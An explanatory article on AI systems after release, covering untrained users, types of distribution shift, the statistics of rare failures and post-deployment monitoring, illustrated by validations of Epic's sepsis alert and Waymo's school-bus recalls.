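# AI systems after release: untrained users, unfamiliar inputs and safety

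## What the operational phase is and in what sense it is the longest

The operational phase of an AI system is the time from its release to its withdrawal, during which people use it for real purposes. Before release, a small group of specialists builds the system and tests it on inputs they choose. After release, the inputs come from users, most of whom have had no training in using the system. This matters for safety because test results support conclusions about later use only to the extent that the use resembles the tests. Software engineering textbooks commonly call the period after delivery the longest in a program's life. For AI systems, this is true in some senses and doubtful in others.

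### The stages of a system's life

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023 and 2024, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It lists seven phases in the life of an AI system: planning and design; collecting and processing data; building a model or adapting an existing one; testing and validation; release; operation and monitoring; and retirement. The phases often repeat and need not occur in order, and an operator may decide to retire a system at any point while it is running. The Recommendation asks that systems stay safe in all phases, under "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions".

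Engineers have tended to divide the early part of a system's life more finely than the late part. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) uses four stages, and three of them (data management, model learning and model verification) come before anybody relies on the result. Verification here means running the trained model on data the developers kept out of training, to test how it handles new inputs. The fourth stage, deployment, covers joining the model to ordinary software, monitoring it in operation and updating it. Data from operation can then be used to train the next model.

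The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI lifecycle stages* reports an exercise in which a language model sorted the contents of a large collection of AI governance documents by OECD lifecycle stage. Risks came up most often in two late stages, "deployment" and "operation and monitoring". These counts measure mentions rather than harms, but they show where the drafters expect problems.

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, while a system is the whole product that people use. Under a recital of the European Union's AI Act, a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, is a system in this sense, and GPT-5.5 is one of the models that have run inside it. The distinction is not always so clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the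 word "model", which comes from a time when such programs represented some outside phenomenon. It also points out that laws like the AI Act put different obligations on the provider of a model and the provider of a system. The distinction also matters for the length of the operational phase, because a system can stay in use while its models are replaced many times.

### Four senses of "longest"

The plainest sense of "longest" is calendar time. Software engineering has extensive evidence going back decades, though it concerns cost more than duration. R. G. Canning wrote about the problem in 1972 in an article called "The Maintenance 'Iceberg'". *Characteristics of Application Software Maintenance*, published by Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins in 1978, surveyed 120 organisations and found that maintenance and enhancement took about half of programmers' time at the 69 that replied. Earlier rough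 estimates were 75 to 80%. Later writers have put maintenance at 80 to 90% of a program's lifetime cost, and in 2008 around 900,000 of the 1.3 million software engineers and programmers in the United States were doing maintenance work.

The survey's figure of half is a share of a department's working hours in a given year, whereas the higher estimates are shares of one program's cost over its whole life, so the survey neither confirms nor refutes them. "Maintenance" is also a misleading word for much of the work, since by some estimates about 80% of it is enhancement (new functions, better performance and adjustment to a changed environment). A good deal of the work counted after delivery is therefore further development. The evidence does indicate that software keeps changing after release and that the changes take a great deal of labour, but it does not measure how long an AI model stays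 in use.

The operational phase can be short for recent language models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex for 14 October, according to the Arabic-language news site El Balad, in *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026). On that timetable, GPT-5.5 was available in OpenAI's main products for 174 days, a little under six months. GPT-5.4-class models had left Codex at the end of August. Whether 174 days is longer than OpenAI spent building GPT-5.5 depends on whether one counts from the final round of training or from the data collection and earlier models that it drew on.

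Even this announcement does not end the model's operational phase. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* explained that developers could still use GPT-5.5 through the API, which lets other companies' software send queries to OpenAI's models. A model can thus disappear from public view and keep running inside products whose users may not know its name.

In calendar time, operation is long for the system but may be quite short for any model inside it. ChatGPT opened on 30 November 2022 and was still growing nearly four years later. In August 2026 OpenAI made another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for its free and low-cost Go plans, as Asianet Newsable reported in *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically moves existing conversations to the new default, so a person may start a conversation with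 one model and finish it with another.

The operational phase is more clearly the longest when measured by the number of inputs. OpenAI was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* (2026). At that rate, a thousand prompts, a reasonable number for testing one particular danger, arrive in about a thirtieth of a second, and a billion arrive in under ten hours. Training also uses enormous amounts of material, but testing is the fair comparison because nobody acts on a model's output during training.

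A public service also has far more people using it than building it. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by the start of December 2026, over 100 million of them paying customers, according to OpenAI figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The report's table starts at 100 million in November 2023. Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) says that about 200 million of the 1.2 billion had come in two months, so at least one weekly user in six had not been a weekly user two months before. A smaller system, such as a tool that a bank builds for a dozen of its own analysts, may have more people working on it than using it. Many systems also affect people who never use them, and the OECD counts these people as stakeholders too.

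ChatGPT's users vary in language, country and age. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Relative growth since July 2023 had been fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries that rank lower on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, schooling and income. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown most in their share of users, in percentage terms. People between 18 and 24 send about half of all messages in India and about a third worldwide, according to Mint's *ChatGPT crosses 100 million weekly users in India*.

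What these people ask for has changed too. Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21% in the latest data (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Requests for practical advice are now the largest share, at 28.1%, and help with coding is down to 4.6%. The drop in coding may partly reflect programmers moving to Codex, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage and excludes both company accounts and Codex. OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use. Its analysis of adoption also excludes users under 18, a group that matters a good deal for safety.

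### What makes a user untrained

An untrained user is someone who has not been taught how a system works, what information it needs or where it fails. The term refers to knowledge of the system, not general education, so a surgeon who opens a chatbot for the first time is an untrained user. Someone who has used it every day for a year is still mostly untrained. People learn from practice what the system can do, but they do not reliably learn where it goes wrong, because they do not notice wrong answers that look right.

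Testers and untrained users differ in what they know. Someone who tests a system on tax questions has usually read about the typical errors of language models and has a list of correct answers. A person who asks the system whether she owes tax on the sale of her car has not read about those errors, and she is asking because she does not know the answer.

Testers' and users' questions also differ in what they leave out. The tester's question includes the country, the tax year, the purchase price and the use of the car, because without these there is no correct answer to score against. The user writes one line and does not mention whether she used the car for business, because she does not know that the answer depends on it. The best reply is to ask her, but a system earns no credit for asking on a test that consists of complete questions with fixed answers.

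Users also have different aims from testers, who want a score or a failure. Users may want a letter finished, a decision confirmed, some company, or occasionally help in hurting somebody. OpenAI sorts messages to ChatGPT into asking (the user wants information), doing (the user wants a piece of work) and expressing (the user shares views or feelings and requests nothing). It is hard to imagine an answer key for expressing messages. The OECD asks for safeguards against both intentional misuse, which covers the harmful requests, and unintentional misuse.

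Trust is probably the difference that affects safety most directly. A tester who sees a wrong answer marks it as wrong and no harm follows, but a user may trust it and act on it. The expected harm per query is the chance of a failure, times the chance that the user acts on it, times the damage if she does. An ordinary test measures only the first factor. The other two depend on the users and their circumstances, so they can't be measured in a test that doesn't include those users.

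When a system has enough users, even rare kinds of user form large groups. If a condition that makes a certain kind of answer dangerous has a base rate (the share of all users who have it) of one in a thousand, a panel of 200 testers drawn at random from all users will probably include nobody with that condition, while 1.2 billion weekly users will include 1.2 million people who have it.

### How the inputs shift

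Developers often assume that the data for training, testing and use all come from one distribution, that is, one stable mix of inputs and right answers. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption and review what happens when it fails. Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it. The mix is then a joint probability P(x, y), and distribution shift means that the mix in use differs from the mix in training or testing:

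P_use(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y)

The joint probability of an input x and an outcome y can be factored in two ways. One is P(x) · P(y | x), how common each input is times how likely each outcome is given that input. The other is P(y) · P(x | y), how common each outcome is times how likely each input is given that outcome. Shifts are usually named according to which of these factors has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between an input and its correct output, P(y | x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. The images are darker, but the model should still label a pedestrian as a pedestrian. The causes they list include worn or blurred sensors, more rain or fog than the designers expected, and use in a place the system wasn't designed for, such as an American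 car on British roads.

The fall in writing's share of ChatGPT requests is at least partly a shift of this kind. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of writing requests and 1% of all others. When writing makes up 34% of requests, the overall failure rate is 0.34 × 0.1% + 0.66 × 1%, or about 0.69%. When writing makes up 21%, the rate is about 0.81%, so failures are 17% more frequent even though the model has not changed. The shares of writing come from the data, but the failure rates are invented for illustration.

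In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same, which means an outcome becomes more or less common but still looks as it did. Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a certain combination of fever and cough, and that 10% of people without flu have it too. If 5% of callers to a clinic have flu in September, a caller with those symptoms has about a 30% chance of having flu. If 30% of callers have flu in January, the chance is about 77%. A program that learned the September probability will greatly underestimate the chance of flu in January, even though the symptoms of flu are the same.

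Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same input now requires a different answer. For example, the correct answer to how much someone may pay into a pension this year without losing the tax relief may change when a new budget takes effect. Hodge and colleagues add the condition that P(x) stays the same, which isolates the effect in theory, but in practice the two often change together. Hodge and colleagues describe a hospital robot that has worked with medical staff and now has to deal with patients in the same building. Patients behave and speak differently, so the inputs change, and the right response to a given input may change as well.

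Feedback shift is a change in inputs or outcomes that the system's own use brings about. If f_t is the system in use at time t, and P_t is the mix of inputs and answers at that time, then

P_(t+1) = D(f_t, P_t)

where D stands for whatever process in the world turns the present mix and the present system into the next mix. A navigation app that sends thousands of drivers down a quiet side street will soon find that the street is no longer quiet, and its earlier estimate of the journey time, correct when it was made, is now wrong. The name refers to a cause, whereas covariate, label and concept shift are patterns in the data; feedback can produce any of them.

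People may also change how they use an AI system as they gain experience with it. OpenAI followed a sample of people who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. After six months they sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Some of this is probably feedback in the strict sense, since people who get a useful answer come back with more ambitious questions. But new features also arrived during those months, and the figures do not separate the two effects.

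### What a clean test can rule out

Rare failures would escape most tests even if nothing ever shifted. Let p be the probability that a query from ordinary use leads to a certain failure. Each single query has its own elicitation probability, the chance that this query, sent once, produces the unwanted behaviour, and p is the average of those chances over all the queries that users send. The probability that m independent test queries show no failure is

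(1 − p)ᵐ

If a failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per query, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, chance of missing it. In a billion queries, the expected number of such failures is 10,000.

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 test queries show no failure | Expected failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100,000 |
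| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

At the July 2025 rate of 2.5 billion prompts a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts would happen 25,000 times a day.

A developer does not know p and has to infer it from the clean test. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if m tests show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/m. This bound is the largest p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives m · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/m.

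A thousand queries without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion queries. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the developer needs 300,000 queries without a failure. To show with the same confidence that a service with 2.5 billion prompts a day will average no more than one failure a day, she needs 7.5 billion, which is three days of the service's traffic. Researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from small tests to failure rates too low to observe directly in those tests, but such methods need further assumptions about how failures are distributed.

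The rule of three assumes independent draws, but the questions in an evaluation set (the fixed collection of inputs on which developers test a system) are often variations on a few templates. A thousand rewordings of fifty questions may provide little more information than the original fifty.

The draws must also come from the same distribution as use. Testers often pick hard or hostile inputs, and Ashmore and colleagues note that a verification set may contain items chosen to probe a particular point. If the system passes every test in such a set, its failure rate in use may be lower than 3/m suggests. But if the set lacks the half-finished questions of untrained users, or was drawn up before the mix of requests changed, the true rate may be far above the bound, and the formula would not show it.

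Two further conditions are easy to overlook. The first is that somebody has to recognise a failure when it occurs, which is easy with a wrong sum but much harder with bad advice that reads well. The second is that the system has to stay the same. A developer who had watched a billion harmless conversations with GPT-5.5 would have strong evidence about that model under those conditions of use, but weaker evidence about its replacement.

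## A sepsis alert that met new hospitals and new patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague at first and doctors miss cases. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical records software covers more than half of US patients, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers have since tested it at hospitals that played no part in building it, and counted its alerts before and during the first wave of COVID-19.

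### How the alert reaches a nurse or doctor

The original version is a logistic regression, which multiplies each item of data by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Emily Barey of Epic told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the model uses 50 items. They include vital signs, test results, other illnesses, past hospital stays and medication orders. Using medication orders proved to be a problem, because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Epic fitted the weights to 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

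The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, an alert appears in the patient's record and prompts a nurse or doctor to consider sepsis. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. These clinicians know sepsis well, but they may know little about when the score is likely to be wrong.

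### The 2021 validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the scores with outcomes for 27,697 adults at Michigan, which had supplied none of Epic's training data. These patients were hospitalised 38,455 times between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 of those stays (7%) involved sepsis.

The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect scoring would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan the AUC was 0.63.

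With the threshold at 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. The 843 it flagged made up about 12% of the alerts, so staff would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had given antibiotics promptly anyway in most of these 843 cases. The other 183 amount to one for every 38 alerts.

### A different definition of sepsis

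Distribution shift may explain some of the fall from around 0.8 to 0.63 at a new hospital, since the patients were different and the training data were several years old. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave another explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of US health authorities. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

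Two definitions of the outcome y give two different relations P(y | x), even for the same patients on the same day. This looks like concept shift, although nothing in the hospital has changed.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* how much the timing of a model's scores alone can affect its measured performance. Using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, they kept the model and the definition of sepsis fixed and varied only which scores they counted. Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests.

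| Scores that count | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Kamran and colleagues attribute the pattern to label leakage, in which the model's inputs already reflect the doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that doctors order a blood culture only when a patient shows symptoms. They therefore learn little from a score that rises after the order. Early scores are also based on fewer test results, which may explain part of the drop.

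Counting late scores instead of ignoring them changed the AUC by 0.25, more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The 2021 validation therefore cannot show that distribution shift caused the gap. Retraining on Michigan's patients might correct for a shift, but a model retrained to predict the moment of treatment would still alert clinicians too late.

### Alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

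The patients changed in spring 2020, when COVID-19 reached the hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, with the alert threshold at 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert on a given day. Three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did. Alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched its alerts off in April after nurses complained that there were too many.

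Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would come to only 14%. The rest of the increase, 410 alerts a day, must reflect sicker patients.

The inputs clearly shifted, but this may not have been pure covariate shift. A patient with a fever and failing breathing might have needed antibiotics in January and had COVID-19 in April. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospital routines for sepsis are designed for bacterial infections and may not suit COVID-19. If the same score now required a different response, there was also concept shift. They did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell from their counts whether the extra alerts were wrong, but getting more alerts than nurses can answer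 is a problem even if the alerts are right.

### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic disputed the 2021 validation. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's argument that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward staff should use a higher one. Epic also objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before real use, and pointed to the 183 patients whom the alert might have helped.

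The point about the threshold is fair for the number of alerts. But 6 is within the range Epic recommends, and a higher threshold would have missed even more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

Epic had better evidence from a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland. Emergency department patients received either standard care or care in which staff also saw the warning. Barey told Siwicki that patients with sepsis got antibiotics almost an hour faster with the warning, had shorter stays and lived longer. A team of pharmacists and doctors responded to the warnings, so the trial tested the score and the team's response together. It suggests that an alert with mediocre accuracy can still help if staff have time to follow it up.

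In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the study counted only scores from before clinicians first responded. The 2021 figure of 0.63 applies to the original version.

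All four sites used the same definition of sepsis, so the original version's range of 0.65 to 0.84 is better evidence of differences between hospitals than the 2021 result. The new version did best where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, and worse at specialist centres whose patients had complicated conditions and long stays. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so the alert could perform very differently at a hospital that copied another's threshold.

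Sepsis was also about three times as common at some sites as at others, which changes how often alerts are right even if the disease looks the same everywhere. At Oregon Health & Science University, where 6.4% of encounters involved sepsis, the threshold that caught 60% of cases gave no alert for 88% of the other patients, and 26% of alerts were right. If the 60% and 88% stayed the same at MetroHealth, where the sepsis rate was 1.8%, label shift alone would reduce the share of correct alerts to about 8%. The actual share was 20%, because the score separated patients with sepsis from the others better at MetroHealth.

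Even the new version produces many false alarms. Staff at the four health systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local adjustment on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86, but judging every score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The second method is closer to a nurse's experience, because a nurse has to decide about each alert without knowing which score will be the patient's highest.

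### An unchanged model after 34 months

None of these studies follows an unchanged model at one hospital for many years with one definition of sepsis, so they cannot show how fast such a model declines. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) ran a rare repeat test of this kind in a different field, which they report in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*. They trained models to recognise places in two old German mines from small distortions of the Earth's magnetic field, which smartphones recorded as people walked through.

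Researchers often test such models by randomly dividing one set of recordings into a training part and a test part. Here each input was 14 seconds of walking, and neighbouring inputs overlapped, so a random division put nearly identical recordings in both parts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random test overstated performance by 0.14 compared with a test on a phone that was absent from training, and by 0.41 compared with a test on a new person. A hospital could make the same mistake, since two scores for one patient 15 minutes apart rely on almost the same data. A sound test has to put all of a patient's scores in the same part.

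After 34 months the team returned to one of the mines with a newer phone and a person whose recordings they had kept out of training. They could reach only 42 of the original 95 location classes (a class is usually a stretch of tunnel walked in one direction). They trained the same configuration 299 times, and 95% of the resulting models had a precision of at least 0.39 there, where guessing would give about 0.02. The researchers report this lower end rather than the average because a user gets one trained model, which may be one of the bad ones. The models had kept much of their usefulness, but the test does not isolate the effect of age, because the phone and the person had also changed and the team had to reconstruct the positions of missing markers.

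### Why a hospital notices decline late

Hospital staff can judge whether an alert was right only after they have waited for the outcome and agreed on what it was. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used in 2026, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff order a culture, give repeated antibiotics and record worsening organ function within certain time windows. Someone has to collect these facts from the patient's record. The 2021 validation was published 20 months after its last patient entered hospital.

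Hospitals with few sepsis cases take even longer to notice that an alert has become worse at catching them. Suppose the share of cases that an alert catches falls from 60% to 50%. In a sample of 100 cases, chance alone typically moves this share by about five percentage points, so a hospital needs roughly 100 cases before a ten-point fall stands out. Michigan, which had about 11 cases a day in the winter of 2024–25, would reach 100 in about nine days, while a small hospital with one case a week would need almost two years.

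The alert also changes the outcome it predicts, which is called feedback shift. Suppose 30 of 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prompted by the alert prevent it in 10 of them. The records will then show 20 correct alerts instead of 30, so the model will look less accurate because the treatment worked. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will learn to classify patients like those 10 as low risk.

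The error can also go the other way. Since cultures and antibiotics are part of the definition of sepsis, an alert that prompts doctors to order them makes the patient more likely to count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, but the original version had already been triggering alerts at all four sites. The Boston hospitals avoided the problem by calculating scores without showing them to staff, but a hospital that already relies on an alert may be unwilling to do that.

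### Monitoring with and without outcomes

The simplest form of monitoring is to count alerts each day. This needs no data on patient outcomes and would have picked up the change in spring 2020 within weeks. But a rise in alerts may mean sicker patients, a model that is performing worse or a fault in the data, and staff can't tell which from the count alone.

If a hospital does collect outcomes, it can set an alarm with a known chance of going off by mistake. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a method that Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022. Let R_0 be the model's error rate in a trial period when it worked acceptably, and R_t its error rate in week t of use. The hospital wants an alarm when the average error rate since release exceeds the old rate by more than a tolerance ε:

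(R_1 + … + R_t) / t > R_0 + ε

The hospital can only estimate these rates from samples, so it calculates an upper bound U_0 on the old rate and a lower bound L_t on the average rate since release. It raises the alarm only when L_t > U_0 + ε. If 1,000 trial cases show a 10% error rate, U_0 is 14.3% by a standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality), with a 2.5% chance that the true rate is higher. With a tolerance ε of five percentage points, the alarm goes off once the hospital can be confident that the average rate since release is above 19.3%.

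The lower bound has to hold in all weeks at once. A hospital that ran a separate test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Here the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, where δ_S is the chance that the upper bound fails and δ_T is the chance that the lower bound fails in at least one week. Setting both to 2.5% limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the system. The guarantee makes no assumption about how patients change, but it requires a random sample of cases from each period. If staff check outcomes only for patients who triggered an alert, the calculation omits the cases that the alert missed.

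The guarantee covers false alarms but doesn't limit how long a real decline can go unnoticed. Averaging over the whole period since release delays detection further. If a model has a 10% error rate for 50 weeks and then jumps to 30%, the average doesn't pass 15% until the 17th week after the jump, even if the hospital knows every outcome immediately.

Methods that estimate a model's current error rate without outcomes for today's patients rely on an assumption instead. Importance weighting reweights old cases with known outcomes to match today's patients. If patients over 80 are now twice as common, each old case over 80 counts double. The estimate is good if the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes, as under covariate shift. It would fail for a new disease that produces familiar readings.

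Importance weighting can also fail when the data are faulty. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated the performance of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. When customers really became less active, the importance-weighted estimate was off by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a simulated database fault recorded zero activity for half the customers, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed. In a hospital, a broken link to the laboratory could make seriously ill patients look like patients who needed no tests.

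Some methods that don't use outcomes do guarantee a limit on false alarms, but Zhang and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the model's calibration, which is hard to check. If a model is calibrated, 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of sepsis will develop it, and likewise for other risk levels. The second version of Epic's score isn't a probability, so a hospital would first have to convert it into one.

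Zhang and colleagues' own method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, uses a few known outcomes together with many predicted ones. A second model guesses the outcome for every patient, and staff establish the true outcome for a small random sample. The estimated error rate for the week is

η · A + (B − η · C)

where A is the error rate among the unchecked patients if the guesses are right, B is the true error rate in the checked sample, and C is the error rate in that sample according to the guesses. The number η sets how much weight the guesses get. Suppose η is 1, A is 12%, B is 15% and C is 10%. The guesses made the model look five points too good in the checked sample, so the estimate becomes 12% + 5%, or 17%.

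Both groups are random samples of the same patients, so the error in the guesses is the same on average in A and C and cancels out. This holds however bad the guesses are, as long as the hospital chooses each week's η using only earlier data. The chance of a false alarm is again at most δ_S + δ_T. Good guesses make the estimate more precise, so the alarm can go off sooner than with the checked cases alone. If the guesses are bad, they can delay the alarm, but the hospital can exclude them by setting η to zero.

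Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images, language model output and telecommunications signals. A hospital using it for sepsis would still have to wait for the outcomes in its checked sample, and some of those outcomes would reflect treatment that an alert had prompted.

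## Waymo's robotaxis and road situations outside their experience

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Like the sepsis alert, its software has to handle places and events that its developers did not test, but it controls the car directly, whereas a nurse or doctor decides how to respond to the alert. Passengers need no instruction and can do little if the car makes a mistake. The police officers, road workers and bus drivers who encounter the cars did not choose to use them.

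Waymo issued five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. A US vehicle recall starts with a formal notice of a safety defect to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns all its cars and can send them new software, so a recall seldom takes them off the road. During the same period, the company claimed that its cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That claim can be true despite the recalls, because rare situations have little effect on an average crash rate.

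### Where the cars may drive and how their software changes

The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is approved to drive itself. Waymo has widened this domain in steps since opening its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2024, a California regulator allowed its cars to drive at up to 65 mph in parts of Los Angeles and the Bay Area, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. Waymo did not start freeway service until 2025. That November, the state extended the permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

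A domain can specify freeways, rain or a speed limit, but it can't list everything that may happen on a road. The federal crash report form has a field for whether the car was inside its domain. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a May 2026 report in which a Waymo car without a driver crashed on a freeway in clear weather, and that field is marked "Yes". A freeway with a closed lane still counts as a freeway, so approval for a type of road doesn't mean that anyone has tested the car on everything that happens there.

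Waymo tests its cars on public roads both with trained specialists behind the wheel and with no one in the driver's seat. It installs new driverless software in part of the fleet before the rest. A Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can order an urgent update or bar the cars from certain roads, and a separate Safety Board decides on recalls. Remote staff can also send guidance to a car when its software is uncertain how to proceed.

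### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo had designed its software to do this, and to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 it released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the new predictions sometimes led the software to classify a waiting robotaxi as an obstacle to the bus, and the robotaxi then drove on while the stop arm was still out. The rule about obstructing buses had not caused this problem before the update, so a change to one component had altered the effect of another.

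The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation after a media report of a single incident. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA inferred that other such incidents had probably happened. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 such incidents. In one of them a student was still in the road, and at least five happened after Waymo had told the district of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but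 Waymo refused because it considered its updates sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, is examining later incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In one January incident, a car stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote worker had wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. New driving software alone would not prevent that mistake.

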